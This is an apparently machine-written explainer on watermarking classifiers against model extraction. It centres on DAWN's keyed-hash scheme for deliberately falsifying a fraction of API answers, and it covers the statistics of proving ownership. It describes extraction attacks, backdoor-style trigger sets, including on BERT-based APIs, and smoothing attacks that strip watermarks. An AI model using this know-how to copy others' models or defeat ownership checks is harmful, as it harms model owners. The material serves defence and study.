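# Watermarking stolen machine-learning models with deliberately false predictions

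## What is a surrogate model, and why do ordinary watermarks not survive the theft?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it may sort photographs by the object they show, or files into harmful and harmless. To build one with machine learning, a developer collects examples, labels each one with its correct class, and runs a training procedure that adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels. Good data, expert labelling and computing time are expensive, so a company that has paid for them often prefers to sell the model's answers and keep the model itself secret. Its clients send inputs to a prediction API, an interface on the company's servers, and typically pay by the query. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run services of this kind.

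This kind of secrecy hides the model's parameters but not its behaviour. Anyone who can query the model can save its answers and train a second model on them. Researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. The original is the victim model and the copy is the surrogate model. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than a hundred papers on the subject, also found "target", "oracle" and "mentor" for the original, and "substitute", "knockoff", "student" and "clone" for the copy.

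Watermarking gives a model's owner a way to prove copying after it happens, while some other defences try to prevent it. A watermark is a secret set of inputs and unusual outputs that a copy reproduces and an independent model does not. In the schemes most relevant here, the unusual outputs are false answers that the owner deliberately gives to paying clients. The owner does this because of how a thief makes a copy.

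### How a thief copies a model through its answers

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) describes four parties. The owner holds the victim model and runs the prediction API. Clients query it, most of them for honest purposes. The thief also queries it and looks to the owner like any other client. Later, a judge, whom the owner must be able to trust with secrets, tests a suspect model and gives a verdict. The judge only sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, so the model must be open to queries. *DAWN* therefore excludes the thief who keeps a copy for private use.

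The theft itself has four steps.

1. The thief chooses inputs. The ideal is natural data from the same source as the owner's training data, and the lack of such data is the thief's main handicap. Thieves make do with related public data, with synthetic inputs, or with a few natural samples and many artificial variations on them.
2. The thief sends the inputs to the prediction API. Some attacks send everything at once. Others alternate between querying and training, and spend each new batch of queries where the current surrogate is least certain.
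3. The thief records the answers. An API may return only the winning class or a probability for every class, and the full list of probabilities gives away more per query.
4. The thief trains the surrogate on the pairs of inputs and answers, and treats each answer as if it were the correct label.

The thief does not need the victim model's parameters, training data or design for this procedure. They can guess a suitable architecture or start from a large public model. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) therefore distinguishes extraction from theft of the model file. The distinction matters because older watermarks work quite well against file theft.

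The quality of the copy depends on the thief's resources. Szyller and colleagues ran two published attacks against victim models without watermarks. The KnockOff attack, which uses natural images, sent 100,000 queries to a traffic-sign classifier with a test accuracy (the share of ordinary test inputs that a model classifies correctly) of 98.4%, and produced a surrogate with 97.4%. Against a classifier of everyday objects in 256 classes, its surrogate reached 72.7%, compared with the victim's 74.6%. PRADA, which relies mainly on synthetic inputs, did much worse. It sent about 25,500 queries to a smaller traffic-sign model with 91.5% accuracy and produced a surrogate with 61.0%. The two attacks also differed in model size and number of queries, so the gap can't be attributed to natural images alone, but a thief with enough data and queries can get a surrogate nearly as accurate as the original.

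The owner could make the answers less useful to a thief by rounding the probabilities, returning only the class, or adding noise. Each measure also makes the service worse for honest clients, whose queries may look exactly like the thief's. This trade-off is the usual argument for settling for proof of theft rather than trying to prevent it.

### Watermarks that the owner trains into the model

The standard way to watermark a neural network originally addressed a different threat, in which a customer buys a model and then resells it or passes it on. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) adapts the backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to give chosen wrong outputs on a chosen set of inputs, called the trigger set, and to behave normally on all others. The paper's formal definition allows a backdoored model at most a small probability ε of error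 on ordinary inputs, and at most the same probability of deviating from the chosen wrong labels on the trigger set.

Backdoors work because large networks have far more parameters than their task needs. The surplus lets them fit labels that follow no rule, which researchers call memorisation. A large enough network can learn to recognise cars and ships from thousands of regular examples and still memorise a hundred arbitrary exceptions.

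Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images to use as triggers and assigned each a random class, such as "automobile". During training they added two trigger images to every batch of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, an unmarked network scored 93.42% on the test set and matched 7% of the trigger labels, roughly what chance would give. A network trained with the trigger set from the start scored 93.81% and matched all 100 labels. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, trigger matches rose from 1% to 100%, while test accuracy fell from 74.01% to 73.67%.

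To prove ownership, the owner shows that the suspect model gives the secret labels to the secret images, which together are called the trigger set. Anyone can query a finished model, note some odd outputs and call them a watermark, so the owner must publish a cryptographic commitment beforehand. This is a sealed record that the owner can open later but cannot alter. The scheme also needs a judge who keeps the trigger set confidential, because an opponent who has seen it can retrain the model on it to remove the watermark.

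Ordinary watermarking assumes, as Adi and colleagues state, that the model's creator embeds the watermark. A buyer who copies the model file also copies the watermark, but a thief who extracts the model trains a new one without the owner's involvement.

### The two-input example

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, illustrate the problem using a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The correct output is 1 if x₁ + x₂ is above 1, and 0 otherwise. The owner adds a watermark by making the network output 1 whenever x₂ = −1, regardless of x₁. No ordinary input has x₂ = −1, so the watermark does not reduce accuracy.

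The victim model computes the sum

R(x₁) + 2·R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1,

where R leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. The output is 1 when the sum is above zero. For ordinary inputs all three R terms are active and the sum reduces to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is exactly the true rule. At x₂ = −1 the middle term vanishes and R(x₂ + 2) equals 1, so the sum is x₁ − 1 + 1 = x₁. That is positive, the output is 1, and the watermark is in place.

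Now the thief sends queries. Wanting a model that works on ordinary inputs, the thief draws x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, records the answers and trains a network of the same shape. The result is

0.96·R(x₁) + 0.54·R(x₂) + 0.54·R(x₂) − 1.

On ordinary inputs this equals 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1, which is very nearly the true rule, so the surrogate is useful to the thief. At x₂ = −1 both x₂ terms are zero, leaving 0.96x₁ − 1. Its largest value, at x₁ = 1, is −0.04, just under the threshold. The surrogate therefore outputs 0 where the victim model outputs 1, and the watermark is lost.

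The case x₁ = 1 is the most favourable to the watermark, and at x₁ = 0.5 the value is −0.52, so the narrow margin does not mean that the mark almost survived. The thief's data contain no trace of the watermark because every query fell between 0 and 1, where the owner's function and the thief's agree almost everywhere. The third term, which carried the mark in the victim model, is used for the ordinary task in the surrogate. Jia and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate this mechanism, so the example does not show how often it operates.

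They also examined a trained network to see why the watermark is lost. They taught a small model with 32 hidden units to read handwritten digits, using a white three-by-three-pixel square in the corner of an image as the watermark trigger. Images with the trigger activated different units from ordinary digits, and fewer of them. The network had split, roughly, into a large part for the task and a small part for the watermark. Querying the model with ordinary digits therefore copies the large part but not the small one.

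### What happens to the mark in larger models

Two sets of experiments, six years apart, tested this explanation. Jia and colleagues favored the thief by providing the victim model's own training inputs, without their labels, and its architecture. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) mainly studied another kind of classifier but also tested conventional neural networks as a reference. They embedded 50 synthetic trigger inputs with random labels. Their thief had a separate fifth of the training data and saw only the winning class for each query.

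| Experiment | Task | Mark on victim model | Mark on surrogate | Test accuracy lost in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 99.98% | 0.31% | 0.24 points |
| | Clothing images | 98.76% | 8.96% | 0.68 points |
| | Spoken words | 98.67% | 3.55% | 0.81 points |
| Poursiami and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 50.0 of 50 | 5.0 of 50 | 0.89 points |
| | Clothing images | 49.7 of 50 | 5.3 of 50 | 3.51 points |
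| | Spoken letters | 50.0 of 50 | 3.0 of 50 | 2.65 points |
| | Motion-sensor readings | 50.0 of 50 | 7.7 of 50 | 4.68 points |

The percentages from Jia and colleagues have the rate at which an unmarked model gives the same outputs subtracted, so zero means no evidence. In the counts from Poursiami and colleagues, chance alone would give about 5 matches in 50 with ten classes, about 2 with the 26 spoken letters, and about 8 with the six kinds of movement. No surrogate passed their ownership test in any of three runs, although the copy of the digit classifier gave the same answer as the victim model on 98.5% of inputs.

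The same watermarks survived almost intact when Poursiami and colleagues let the thief take the marked neural networks directly and continue training them on the same auxiliary data. Between 49.7 and 50.0 of the 50 matches remained. Extraction therefore defeats the watermark because the copy never acquires it.

Jia and colleagues also tested two harder image tasks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but these show less because the ordinary watermark reached only 19.9% and 8.4% on the victim model itself, leaving little for extraction to remove. For graph neural networks, which classify items in a network of connections, *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) compares four embedded watermarks on a dataset of computer products. All four could be verified on the protected model, but three fell to 0%, 10.0% and 14.7% on the surrogate.

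### Marking the copy through the answers

A watermark that labels an abstract picture "automobile" does not affect clients, because they never submit that picture. A thief doesn't submit it either, so the surrogate never learns the label. Jia and colleagues conclude that ordinary watermarks in general do little harm to clients and are easily lost in theft for the same reason. They propose training the victim model so that the watermark and the task share the same internal features.

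When a thief trains a surrogate model, the owner doesn't control the training but still supplies the labels. If the owner gives a false answer to one of the thief's queries, that answer enters the thief's training set in the region where the surrogate has to be accurate. Szyller and colleagues use this in DAWN (Dynamic Adversarial Watermarking of Neural Networks), which places a component in front of the prediction API to replace the correct answers to a small, secretly chosen fraction of queries with false ones. Those queries become the trigger set, which a judge can later use to test the suspect model.

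Suppose the thief in the two-input example asks about the point (0.9, 0.8) and receives 0 instead of the correct answer, 1. The toy surrogate could hardly adjust its rule to fit a single point and would most likely treat the answer as noise. A network with millions of parameters can memorise it. Thieves also have good reason to use large networks, because earlier work on extraction found that the surrogate needs at least as much capacity as the victim model for the copy to succeed. Regularisation techniques discourage a network from memorising stray examples, but Szyller and colleagues expect them to have little effect on networks with far more capacity than they need.

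The DAWN paper presents its scheme as the first to use watermarking against model extraction. The owner has less control than in Adi and colleagues' scheme, because the trigger inputs must come from the queries clients send, and the thief may adjust the training to keep the watermark out. The owner also cannot tell which client is the thief, so honest clients receive false answers at the same rate.

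## How does the victim decide which answers to falsify?

DAWN places a component in front of the prediction API. For each query, this component uses the input and a secret key to compute whether to falsify the victim model's answer and, if so, what to return instead. The result does not depend on the client's identity, the time or the number of earlier queries.

### The keyed hash

A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits. The same data always give the same bits, but changing a single pixel of an image changes about half of them, in a pattern that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. Anyone can compute SHA-256, so if the owner used it alone, a thief who knew the scheme could hash each input first and submit only those that the owner would answer truthfully. HMAC-SHA-256 prevents this by mixing a secret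 key into the calculation, so that only someone with the key can compute the result.

Szyller and colleagues apply HMAC-SHA-256 to the input and cut the 256 bits in half.

1. DAWN reads the first 128 bits as a whole number, which lies between 0 and 2¹²⁸ − 1. If the number is below r_w × 2¹²⁸, DAWN falsifies the answer. Here r_w is the watermarking rate, the share of all queries that receive a deliberate false answer.
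2. For those queries, DAWN uses the last 128 bits as the key for a shuffle of the victim model's class probabilities. The client receives the shuffled list.

The hash behaves like a random draw, so a fraction r_w of all inputs falls under the threshold. The abstract of the published paper gives 0.5% of queries as an example. The owner chooses r_w according to how many false answers are needed to prove ownership.

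The shuffle takes its key from the last 128 bits because the first decision doesn't affect them. At a rate of 0.5%, every number under the threshold begins with seven zeros, so a shuffle keyed with the bits used for that decision would favour some orderings over others.

The shuffle is the Fisher-Yates algorithm, a standard way to put a list in random order. It starts at the last position and swaps the item there with the item at a randomly drawn position, which may be the same one. It then moves up one place and repeats the swap, drawing only from the remaining positions, until it reaches the top. If the draws are fair, every ordering is equally likely. DAWN derives the draws from the hash, so the same input always gives the same ordering.

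DAWN shuffles at most the 34 largest probabilities. This limit comes from its 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, just enough to cover the roughly 3.0 × 10³⁸ orderings of 34 items. With 35 items there would be about 10⁴⁰ orderings, most of which no key could produce. For a classifier with 256 classes, the other 222 probabilities, all of them small, keep their positions.

### One query worked by hand

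Suppose, for example, that the hash has only 16 bits and the watermarking rate is 5%. The first eight bits determine whether DAWN falsifies the answer, and the last eight are the key for the shuffle. The first eight bits encode a number from 0 to 255, so the threshold is 0.05 × 256 = 12.8, and DAWN falsifies the answer when the number is 12 or less.

A client sends a photograph of a coat to the victim model, a classifier with four classes. The model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to coat, 0.20 to shirt, 0.07 to dress and 0.03 to bag. The keyed hash of the photograph is 00000111 10110100. Its first half equals 7 in decimal and its second half equals 180. DAWN falsifies the answer because 7 is below the threshold of 12.8.

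The toy version gets its draws by repeatedly dividing 180. Dividing 180 by 4 gives 45 with remainder 0, 45 by 3 gives 15 with remainder 0, and 15 by 2 gives 7 with remainder 1. A remainder of 0 stands for position 1, 1 for position 2, and so on.

| Step | Exchange | Coat | Shirt | Dress | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model's prediction | | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Remainder 0 | Position 4 with position 1 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
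| Remainder 0 | Position 3 with position 1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Remainder 1 | Position 2 with itself | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.70 |

The client reads "bag, 0.70". The four values are the ones the model computed, so the false answer has the same confidence as a truthful one, and the client can't tell from its form that it is false. The owner adds the photograph and the label "bag" to the trigger set recorded for this client.

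A shuffle sometimes leaves the top label unchanged. If the second half of the hash had been 214, the remainders would have been 2, 2 and 1. The shuffle would then have swapped only dress and bag, and the client would still have read "coat, 0.70". Six of the 24 orderings of four items leave the largest probability in place. In general, the chance is one in n for n shuffled classes, so with ten classes a tenth of the selected queries keep their original label. These queries are useless as evidence because any decent model would give the same answer. The verification procedure of Szyller and colleagues therefore requires the false label to differ from the victim model's true prediction.

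### Why repeated queries must get the same answer

An owner could more simply falsify each answer at random, with a fixed probability, but a thief could then find most of the false answers by repeating queries. At a rate of 0.5%, a thief who sends 100,000 inputs once each collects about 500 false answers and can't tell which they are. A thief who sends each input twice gets two different answers on up to 995 of them, and a third query settles nearly all of those. Only two or three inputs would receive a false answer both times, so the thief gets an almost clean training set by paying for about twice as many queries.

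With the keyed hash, a repeated query gets the same answer as the first, so the thief learns nothing by comparing them. DAWN uses the hash both to decide whether to falsify an answer and to choose the false label. If the owner always falsified the photograph of the coat but drew a new false label each time, the client would see "bag", then "dress", then "shirt", and would know that something was wrong.

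A thief can also open several accounts, or several thieves can pool their answers. If the owner used a different key for each account, a photograph that got a false answer on one account would usually get the unaltered answer on another, and the mismatch could reveal that an answer had been falsified. DAWN therefore has to use one key for the whole service, so that an input gets the same answer whoever sends it.

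A thief who spreads 100,000 queries over ten accounts leaves about 50 false answers in each account's record, instead of 500 in one. A surrogate trained on the pooled answers still learns all 500, but the owner has to find the match in ten shorter records, each of which is weaker evidence.

Replacing the key later, perhaps because it has leaked, could help a thief find the false answers. DAWN falsifies a different set of inputs under the new key, so a thief who has kept the old answers can resubmit the same inputs and look for changes. About 0.5% of the answers would revert to the truth and another 0.5% would become false. The owner could hide this by replacing the key when updating the model, since an update changes some answers anyway.

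### Why similar inputs need similar treatment

The hash is useful here because changing one pixel scrambles all its bits, but this also creates a weakness. If a thief alters the photograph of the coat very slightly, the victim model will almost certainly make the same prediction, yet the chance that DAWN also falsifies its answer to the altered copy is only r_w. The thief has in effect repeated the query, so the calculation with the coin applies again.

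Some extraction attacks start from a few natural images and generate many artificial variations, so they send the owner clusters of near-identical inputs. If the owner's model labels one image in a cluster "bag" and the other thirty "coat", the thief can easily spot the odd answer. Even a thief who does not look for it trains a surrogate on thirty examples that contradict the watermark.

*Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested a smoothing attack, in which the thief deliberately averages the answers over several altered copies of each input. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, a plain extraction attack produced a surrogate with a test accuracy of 85.44% that repeated 49.11% of DAWN's recorded false answers. With smoothing, the surrogate's accuracy was 85.06% and it repeated only 6.45%. The 49% probably reflects the set-up more than DAWN itself, because Xu and colleagues assumed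 that thieves sent only half of all queries, so about half of the recorded triggers would never have reached the surrogate. DAWN avoids that dilution by keeping a separate record for each client. The fall from 49% to 6% is still large. The paper describes DAWN only as random label changes on a subset of queries, with no provision for similar inputs, so the result most likely shows what happens when that provision is missing.

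Szyller and colleagues designed a three-step mapping function that converts the input into a coarser description before the hash. Near-identical inputs therefore produce the same data to hash and get the same decision.

1. The owner passes the input through the victim model as far as a layer in the middle of the network and reads off the values there. This list of numbers is an embedding, an internal description of the input. Each number in it is a feature.
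2. The function compares each feature with that feature's median, the value that half of all inputs exceed. It writes 1 if the feature is above the median and 0 if it is below.
3. DAWN applies HMAC-SHA-256 to the resulting string of zeros and ones instead of the raw input.

DAWN uses a middle layer as a compromise. Layers near the input still carry the fine detail of the pixels, including any noise the thief adds. Layers near the output keep little except the class, so nearly all images of coats would produce the same string, and DAWN would have to falsify the answers for all of them or for none.

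Setting each feature's cut-off at the median has a similar purpose. It divides the inputs evenly, so each bit separates them as well as a single bit can. If the cut-off were so low that almost every input exceeded it, the bit would almost always be 1 and would not help to distinguish inputs.

The function tolerates small amounts of noise, but it fails when the noise pushes a feature across its median. Suppose the embedding of an image has four features with the values 0.80, −0.30, 2.10 and 0.05, and the medians are 0.50, 0.10, 1.00 and 0.04. The string is 1011. The thief adds a little noise, and the features become 0.77, −0.28, 2.20 and 0.045. Each is still on the same side of its median, so the string is still 1011 and DAWN gives the same answer. With slightly more noise, the last feature drops to 0.03 and the string becomes 1010. The hash is now entirely different, so DAWN decides anew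 whether to falsify the answer.

One changed bit is enough to undo the protection, and real embeddings have many more than four features. If an embedding has 128 features and a small alteration independently pushes each of them across its median with a probability of one in a thousand, the whole string stays the same 88% of the time. If the probability is one in a hundred, it stays the same only 28% of the time. A coarser description, such as one with fewer features, is more stable but also makes unrelated inputs collide. If they collide on a string that falls under the threshold, the owner gives false answers to a whole group of different inputs. Szyller and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping function has limits. It also depends on the victim model, so retraining the model changes the strings too, unless the owner keeps using the old network to compute them.

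In their main experiments, Szyller and colleagues replaced this mapping function with the identity function, so DAWN hashed the raw input. They tested the median-based function separately, and only on handwritten digits. Their main results therefore show how well a surrogate learns false answers when the thief accepts each answer without checking it. If the thief sends clearly different natural images, the two functions should give similar results, because with either one DAWN would decide separately for each image whether to falsify the answer. The main experiments provide no evidence that DAWN withstands a thief who compares the answers to altered copies of an image.

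Neural Honeytrace, a system by Xu and colleagues, handles similar inputs without a hash. The owner makes a secret set of watermark patterns by splicing ordinary images together. For each query, the system measures how close the input is to these patterns in the victim model's last feature layer and gives the closeness a score s between 0 and 1. It then changes the label to a fixed target class with probability s^β, where β is a constant greater than 1 that the owner chooses. With β = 2, an input with s = 0.5 would get the target label one time in four. When the victim model's confidence in its prediction is at least 95%, the system first squares s, so the same input would get the target label only one time in sixteen. This leaves many of the model's most reliable answers unchanged.

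Similar inputs have similar values of s, so they have a similar chance of a false answer. Averaging over altered copies does not remove this pattern, because it lies in how often the target label appears across a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Under the smoothing attack, the surrogate still gave the target class on 68.8% of the owner's test inputs. However, the rule as it stands is not deterministic, so a client who sends the same file twice can get two different answers, and an honest client who notices has good reason to distrust the service.

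### What the scheme requires of the public service

DAWN needs no change to the training of the victim model, but it does place conditions on the service that the owner runs.

- **Every client receives false answers at the rate r_w.** Even an exemption for trusted customers would give thieves an obvious account to buy or borrow. The price of the watermark therefore falls on the whole clientele, and what it amounts to depends on what clients do with the answers.
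- **A false answer is permanent.** Determinism means that a client who doubts an answer and asks again gets the same one, with the same confidence. Another client who submits the same input also gets it. With a mapping function, a slightly different version of the input usually gets it too. The usual ways of checking a surprising result by repeating the measurement do not work here, and the better the owner implements the scheme, the less they work.
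- **The owner must keep the key secret and maintain a record for each client.** A thief who obtained the key could compute which answers were false (with the mapping function, the thief would also need the embedding). The record has to contain the inputs themselves, because the judge must send them to the suspect model.
- **The thief must have no independent idea of the right answer.** Szyller and colleagues assume that the thief has no prior expectation of what the API will return. This is reasonable for someone who queries the API precisely because they lack labels. It is less secure for photographs, since anyone can see that a coat is not a bag, although looking through 100,000 images by eye is expensive. A thief who can consult a rival service, or who already has a rough model, also has some expectation. How often such a thief can pick out the false answers is a matter for experiment.

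*Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (2021) objects that the provider has to save every user's mislabelled queries, and that checking a suspect model against millions of triggers takes enormous computation. Szyller and colleagues consider the storage for a service with a million clients. A rough estimate suggests that storage is the smaller problem, at least for small inputs. If each of the million clients sends 10,000 queries and 0.5% of the answers are falsified, the owner accumulates 50 triggers per client, or 50 million in all. A small colour photograph like those in CIFAR-10 takes about 3 kilobytes, so the archive would take roughly 150 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk. With one-megabyte inputs, it would take 50 terabytes.

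Checking is harder, because an owner who finds a suspicious model usually doesn't know which client made it and may have to send it triggers from every client. Sending all 50 million would be slow, expensive and conspicuous. Because each client's triggers are recorded separately, the owner can instead send a few from each client and rule out clients whose false answers the model doesn't repeat. Even five triggers per client would require five million queries to someone else's service.

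### What changes when there are only two classes

Many commercial classifiers answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a file is harmful or a payment is fraudulent. DAWN's selection step works for them as it is, but its falsification step would have to be changed.

With only two classes, a random shuffle of the probabilities leaves the answer unchanged half the time, because two probabilities have only two orderings and one of them is the original. Of 100,000 queries at a rate r_w of 0.5%, DAWN would select 500 and change only about 250. The other 250 would be useless as triggers because their answers would still be the model's own. The owner can fix this by swapping the two probabilities whenever the first half of the hash falls under the threshold. A file that the model rates 0.93 harmful and 0.07 harmless then comes back as 0.07 harmful and 0.93 harmless, and the second half of the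 hash is no longer needed. Keeping the random shuffle and doubling the threshold would change about the same number of answers, but with a forced swap r_w remains the true share of answers that change.

Forcing a change also makes sense with more classes. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) used a DAWN-style watermark on 0.1% of queries to language models. One of its tasks, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Randomly shuffling the three probabilities would leave the top answer unchanged a third of the time, so the paper used only permutations that changed it. The other task, answering questions about a passage of text, has no classes to shuffle, so the false answer was a single word that had little overlap with the model's real answer.

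A thief who detects a false answer also gains more when there are only two classes. In the clothing example, a thief who learns that "bag" is false knows only that the victim model predicted coat, shirt or dress, and can either discard the photograph or guess. With two classes, a thief who learns that "harmless" is false knows that the model predicted "harmful". The thief can then reverse the label and keep the example, which removes the watermark and recovers the model's prediction. If the API returned probabilities, swapping them restores the model's exact output.

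The rarity of false answers gives the owner some protection against a thief who tries to detect and reverse them. Suppose the thief has a test that catches 99% of the false answers and wrongly flags only 1% of the true ones. Among 100,000 answers with 500 false ones, the test flags 495 false answers and 995 true ones. If the thief reverses all the flagged labels, the training set will contain about 1,000 labels that differ from the victim model's original predictions, twice as many as before. Reversing helps only when more than half the flagged answers are false. When 0.5% of all answers are false, that requires a false-alarm rate below about 0.5%. The thief could instead discard all 1,490 flagged examples, losing about 1.5% of the training data and leaving only five false answers.

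A deliberately false answer differs from the victim model's prediction, which may itself be wrong. Shuffling a wrong prediction usually produces another wrong one when there are many classes, but reversing it always produces the right answer when there are two. If a two-class victim model errs on 2% of inputs, about one in 50 of its deliberately false answers is correct.

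## How many false answers does a proof of ownership need?

A surrogate model repeats the owner's false answers because it learned them, but an innocent model may repeat a few by luck. The owner needs enough triggers (queries given false answers) to rule out luck. Dividing that number by the number of queries a thief must send gives the watermarking rate r_w. Every client receives false answers at this rate.

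### The verification test

The judge sends every input in the trigger set to the suspect model and counts the answers that differ from the recorded false ones. If their share is below the tolerated error rate e, the judge treats the model as a copy. With 109 triggers and e = 0.5, the judge needs at least 55 matching answers.

Szyller and colleagues work out how often an unrelated model would pass this test. They assume that it matches any one false answer with probability 1/m, where m is the number of classes, as if it guessed at random. It then misses a given trigger with probability (m − 1)/m. If the triggers are independent of one another, a particular pattern of i misses among n triggers has the probability ((m − 1)/m)ⁱ × (1/m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(n, i) such patterns, the number of ways to choose i items out of n. The model passes with any number of misses from 0 up to k, which is e × n rounded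 down, so its total chance of passing is

P = Σ C(n, i) · ((m − 1)/m)ⁱ · (1/m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k.

With five triggers and e = 0.5, a suspect model may miss up to two and still pass. If it guesses at random among ten classes, the chance of exactly three matches is 0.0081, of four 0.00045 and of five 0.00001, so its chance of passing is about 0.0086. With two classes, each of the 32 patterns of hits and misses is equally likely and 16 of them pass, so a guessing model passes half the time.

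The tolerated share of misses, e, has to exceed the share of false answers that a genuine copy fails to learn and stay below (m − 1)/m, the share that a guessing model misses on average. (The DAWN paper prints this upper limit as (1 − m)/m, which is negative and evidently a slip.) With many classes, there is a lot of room between the two limits. With 256 classes, 70 triggers keep the chance that a guessing model passes below 2⁻⁶⁴, even if the judge tolerates misses on 80% of them.

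### The rates in the DAWN paper

Szyller and colleagues require a confidence of 1 − 2⁻⁶⁴, which leaves a chance of about 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ that a proof arises by luck. They assume a service with a million clients, so the owner may have to test a million watermarks. Each test adds to the chance of a false proof, so the chance per test must be a million times smaller, below 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶. They set e at 0.5 and take the number of queries from earlier work on extraction.

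| Victim model | Classes | Queries in the attack | Triggers needed | r_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | 10 | 25,600 | 109 | 0.426% |
| Traffic signs, small network | 43 | 25,520 | 47 | 0.184% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 10 | 160,000 | 109 | 0.068% |
| Traffic signs, large network | 43 | 100,000 | 47 | 0.047% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 10 | 100,000 | 109 | 0.109% |
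| Everyday objects, large network | 256 | 100,000 | 27 | 0.027% |

The formula reproduces all three trigger counts. For ten classes, the chance first drops below the target at 107 triggers. It rises back above the target at 108, where the rounding allows one more miss, and stays below it from 109 on.

The rate in the table's last column is the number of triggers divided by the number of queries, |T|/N. The paper's text inverts this fraction, giving r_w = N/|T|, which would make the first row's rate 235.

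These rates depend on the owner's estimate of the fewest queries a thief needs to copy the model. If someone could copy the large CIFAR-10 model with 10,000 queries instead of 100,000, a rate of 0.109% would leave about 11 triggers in the copy, a tenth of what the proof requires.

The figure of 109 is also an average, since the keyed hash picks queries as if at random. With ten classes, DAWN's plain shuffle leaves the original label on top a tenth of the time, so an owner who uses it would end up with about 98 usable triggers. The chance of passing by luck is then about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per test and 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ over a million clients. That misses the target by a factor of 300, but the difference would not matter in court.

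Other schemes need far fewer false answers. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024), the owner trains a language model to give secret answers to ten questions, each answer chosen from 256 candidates. Two correct answers establish ownership. A model that guessed among the 256 candidates would pass about once in 1,500 attempts. A real model can produce any word in its vocabulary, so it would guess the secret answers less often.

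### The calculation for two classes

The DAWN paper does not test a two-class model. If the owner of such a model always reverses the answer on a selected query, every trigger counts. A model that guesses at random then matches each trigger with probability 1/2, so e has to stay below 0.5. DAWN's setting of e = 0.5 does not work here, however many triggers the owner collects.

The table below uses the same formula and the same target of 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶. Each trigger count is the smallest for which that count and every larger one meet the target, the same rule that gave 109.

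| Tolerated error rate e | Triggers needed | r_w for 25,600 queries | r_w for 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no misses) | 84 | 0.33% | 0.084% |
| 0.1 | 152 | 0.59% | 0.15% |
| 0.2 | 287 | 1.12% | 0.29% |
| 0.3 | 671 | 2.62% | 0.67% |
| 0.4 | 2,736 | 10.7% | 2.74% |

The number of triggers needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the distance between e and 0.5, so raising e from 0.3 to 0.4 requires about four times as many.

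Choosing e = 0.1 would require only slightly more triggers than in the ten-class case, but the copy would then have to repeat 90% of the false answers. The surrogates that Szyller and colleagues extracted repeated between 71% and 100%. Suppose that a two-class surrogate also repeats 71%. At e = 0.1, the test would not identify it as a copy. At e = 0.3 with 671 triggers, the surrogate is allowed to miss 201 and would miss about 195 on average, so the test would still fail to identify it more than a quarter of the time by chance. An owner who expects copies of this quality needs e somewhat above 0.3 and well over 671 triggers.

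More triggers also take longer to check. Szyller and colleagues measured 9 milliseconds per answer from their largest model, so testing 100,000 clients' watermarks of 27 triggers each takes about seven hours on one graphics processor, or a week with 671 triggers each. A first screening at a confidence of 1 − 2⁻¹⁶ needs only five triggers per client for 256 classes, or 25 for two classes at e = 0.1.

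### Does an innocent model guess at random?

The 1/m figure applies to a model that picks classes at random. A competitor's product is usually right and the recorded answers are usually wrong, so the product should match them much less often than random guessing would. A ten-class model with 90% accuracy that spreads its mistakes evenly gives any particular wrong label about 1.1% of the time, compared with 10% in the formula.

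Measurements support this. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained independent models and checked them against DAWN trigger sets of 100 inputs. The best-matching model repeated 1% of the false answers on CIFAR-10, 3% on ten classes of ImageNet photographs, and 7% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces used as a two-class task. However, their count excludes matches where the recorded "false" answer is true.

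The omitted matches matter with two classes, because reversing a wrong prediction gives the correct answer, which an accurate competitor also gives. An independent two-class model matches a trigger exactly when it disagrees with the victim model's original prediction. If both models independently err on 2% of inputs, they disagree on 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.9% of them. Half of those matches come from triggers where the victim model was wrong. An innocent model would therefore match about six of 152 triggers, while the formula gives 76.

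So for ordinary inputs the assumption of 1/2 is very cautious, and it is why the two-class proof needs so many triggers. If the judge could take 4% as the matching rate of innocent models, 59 triggers would meet the same target even at e = 0.5. Liu and colleagues describe thresholds of this kind, which the judge sets before any dispute by training some independent models and some extracted ones and averaging their matching rates. For DAWN on CelebA, the average was 26%, which allows a model to miss 74% of the triggers. A model that guessed at random between two classes would pass that test, but it would be useless as a face classifier.

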